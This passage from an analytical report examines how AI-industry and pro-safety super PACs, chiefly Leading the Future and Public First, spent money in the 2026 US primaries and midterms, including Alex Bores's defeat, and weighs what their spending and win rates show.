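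The complaint was also strange coming from this network, because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale had given money to its Republican arm. Vlasto did mention AI to the press, accusing Bores of appeasing his "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". The network's strategists probably thought that a Manhattan Democrat who learned about the RAISE Act would like Bores more.

Most of Public First's spending on Bores came late in the race. By June 5, Leading the Future had reported spending $6.3 million against him and Public First $3.5 million for him, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a log of federal filings. Public First's total then rose to $13.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Three of the five ads in one commercial break during a televised debate were about Bores, Fortune (2026) reported. In one of the ads supporting him, a robotic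 voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC trying to destroy him.

### What Bores's defeat meant

Micah Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Both supported AI safety law. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies involved in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

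The industry may still have gained something, because Bores would probably have spent more of his time in Congress on AI than Lasher will. Bores has a degree in computer science and had already steered a frontier safety bill through a legislature.

It is unclear whether Bores lost because of the attack. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, noted that Lasher had been expected to win and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. By Rogelberg's count, Public First and other pro-safety super PACs spent a total of $19 million supporting Bores. That is slightly more than Leading the Future and Bloomberg spent together, so Bores did not lose for lack of money.

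Nathan Calvin of Encode, an ally of Bores, argued that Leading the Future's attack had helped Bores. Calvin said Bores was polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. This is plausible, but little-known candidates often start in single digits and rise as voters learn their names. The $19 million spent for Bores would have helped make his name known, whatever voters thought of the attack.

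Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

### How much the AI groups spent

Published totals for the whole election differ widely, mainly because they count different things:

- **$72.3 million** is what AI-focused super PACs had reported spending for or against federal candidates by November 6. Gage took this figure from a tracker run by the news site Transformer.
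- **$79 million** is a similar count by Tech Influence Watch, the writer Molly White's tracker, covering 68 House and Senate seats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, used this one.
- **$107 million** is what AI super PACs had raised by August, when they had spent only $55.5 million, according to Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. Totals above $110 million probably also count money raised.
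- **$237 million** is what a broader set of 17 groups had raised by June, according to Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026).
- **$250 million** includes the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which spent far more than the AI groups did. It comes from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

The lowest figure is probably too low because it includes only $27.9 million for Leading the Future and its allies. Citation Needed's *Networks* shows that the network had spent $24.7 million by July, and WIRED, cited by Stan, reported that the network then spent about $10 million on the general election. That makes almost $35 million, close to the $37.3 million in Citation Needed's later count.

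Leading the Future spent $37.3 million on candidates, less than the $44.4 million spent by groups that wanted stronger rules, according to Transformer's tracker. These figures leave out most state races and nonprofits' issue advertising. In May 2026, for example, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators and promoted them through its nonprofit, which did not have to disclose how much it spent on each.

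### Why a high win rate proves little

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future had copied, said the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted slightly differently and grouped the races by how close they were.

| Fairshake's races | Number | Won | Win rate |
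|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

A super PAC can raise its win rate by spending small amounts on candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake's 56 percent win rate in close races is more informative, because money is more likely to change the result of a close race, but it doesn't prove influence. Fairshake's side won ten of the 18 races, one more than would be expected from choosing sides by coin toss. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to races its side lost.

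The two AI networks had similar records in the primaries. By July, candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of their 26 completed primaries, according to a CNBC article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Candidates backed by Public First had won 10 of 11, and only Bores had lost. Many of these candidates did not need the help. Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon backed by Leading the Future, won her primary with 78 percent of the vote. Both networks backed the Republican Kevin Hern for the Senate in Oklahoma, so both could count his victory, although they want very different AI laws.

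White's separation of safe and competitive races can also be misleading if it is based only on the November election, because a seat that is safe for Republicans may still have a contested Republican primary. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober in one crowded Texas primary, nearly half of all advertising for him, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He won the nomination. If the network's money changed who will sit in the next Congress, it most likely did so in primaries like this one.

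The AI and cryptocurrency industries had mixed results in the Illinois Democratic primaries in March 2026, where they "spent big and lost often", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). The largest loss was the $10.3 million that the cryptocurrency industry spent opposing Juliana Stratton's Senate campaign. Leading the Future's main loss was the $1.4 million it spent supporting Jesse Jackson Jr.

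### The November results

Both AI networks largely avoided close general-election races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores.

The table shows how the candidates Gage names did in November. It leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

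| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25) | None |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | None | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1) |
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7), Scott Wiener (California 11) | None |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2), Scott Singer (Florida 25), Alex Mealer (Texas 9) |

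Leading the Future spent heavily in only one close general election, South Carolina's. It spent $5.2 million backing Graham, including money for her primary runoff, but Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

The other two losses are weaker evidence about the network's judgment. The network first backed Flint in April, when Fox News described his Montana district as reliably Republican, and spent $877,000 on him before the June primary. The $509,000 it spent on Buckhout in North Carolina also went to her primary, which she won. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from tech workers, then spent $612,000 against her in the general election.

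The two networks were on opposite sides in Florida's 25th district, and Leading the Future's candidate won. Public First had spent about $860,000 on Singer and $740,000 against another Republican, Daniel Franzese.

Supporters of SB 1047 probably welcomed Wiener's win most, since he wrote the bill and will now be able to write federal law. But his San Francisco seat is safe for Democrats, so the general election there did not show whether Public First's money could affect a result.

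Excluding its spending on Bores, Public First had spent about $6.5 million backing Republicans and $2.4 million backing Democrats by late October. It wanted both parties to support AI rules, but the election left it with few new Republican allies.

### The Democratic wave

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Of the 13 candidates in the table, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of them. Predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right for eight.

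The same problem affects the most impressive record of the election. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, another super PAC that attacked candidates it linked to the AI industry, went 11 for 11 against their targets, but both opposed Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had only ten distinct targets. Nine were Republicans, whose defeats a Democratic wave could explain. It cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, whom Leading the Future had named in April among the Democrats it would support. But he is only one candidate, and voters may have had other reasons to reject him.

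In White's first count, published the morning after the election, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. It had spent $74.7 million on those nine races, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on Ohio's Senate race. The count also included spending by the Alliance for a Better Future, which called for stronger AI safeguards when it started in March. In Kansas, the Alliance ran an ad that promoted AI and warned against regulation by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, so it is hard to say whether its losses were defeats for supporters or opponents of AI regulation.

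A better method would compare candidates who received AI money with similar candidates who did not. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, could serve as one of the latter. He lost a race that the Cook Political Report had rated a toss-up, and Citation Needed's *Elections* lists no AI super PAC spending in that race. If Republicans like him lost by about the same margins as those the networks supported, the money probably made little difference.

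The comparison would need ratings from before the spending began. Citation Needed uses ratings from late October, when months of advertising could already have affected them. Researchers would also have to account for how super PACs choose races. If Leading the Future spent heavily in South Carolina because Graham was in trouble, her defeat does not show that its support hurt her. With so few close races, even a careful study might detect only a large effect.

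### Whether the money frightened politicians

Leading the Future could have succeeded by deterring legislators from taking up AI legislation, even if it lost every close race. Kovacevich thought super PACs spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians". Here the signal was that anyone who led a push for AI rules without consulting the industry would become a target.

Some evidence suggests that politicians noticed the money. According to a news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), operatives in both parties privately considered Leading the Future one of three forces that every campaign in a competitive primary had to consider. Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had told candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI. He had an interest in saying so, and party leaders might have given that advice only because few people base their vote on AI.

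Hochul secured a weaker version of the RAISE Act a month after Leading the Future named Bores as its target. The timing also suggests that election money may have influenced the rewriting, but investors had already been lobbying her for months.

The money may have rewarded existing allies more than it persuaded anyone new. By late May 2026, Leading the Future's Republican arm had spent $260,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, who released his draft federal law to override state rules on AI development on June 4. A network that wants one national standard would naturally support a congressman who was writing one, so its spending is weak evidence that it influenced the draft.

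The spending did not deter other legislators. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, it said it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Within a year, California and New York had frontier safety laws and the Illinois legislature had passed a bill. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won his race the day Bores lost.

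Many candidates decided that attacking technology companies would help them. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress and governor ran ads against the technology industry or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). These ads do not prove that candidates were no longer afraid of the subject Leading the Future cared about most, because opposing a data center is much easier than sponsoring a testing law.

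In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) argued that Fairshake's method had worked because most voters paid little attention to cryptocurrency, whereas Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI. The claim about AI is doubtful. In a Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other. A simpler explanation is that most voters already wanted rules for AI, so an attack by the industry gave its target something to boast about. Bores called the spending against him "a credential".

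The strongest effect of such threats would be to deter legislators from introducing bills, which would also be the hardest effect to detect because nobody records those decisions. Researchers could compare how the number of AI safety bills changed after August 2025 in the four states Leading the Future named first and in other states. They could also check whether legislators facing a difficult primary became less willing to sponsor one.

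### The networks' own verdicts

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, and its co-founder Brad Carson told Politico, "We showed our might." Carson overstated his side's success, since more than half of Public First's spending went to Bores, who lost, and four of its five Republican candidates in the table also lost.

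Leading the Future told Politico that it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares." It had more than $20 million left, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice. Saving the money may have been sensible in a year when Republicans were losing, but avoiding close races also makes a network that depends on fear less intimidating.

Fortune found that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, and WIRED concluded that Leading the Future had not really affected the midterms.

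The Guardrails Alliance said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, Public First may suffer as well, because its largest known donor is an AI company.
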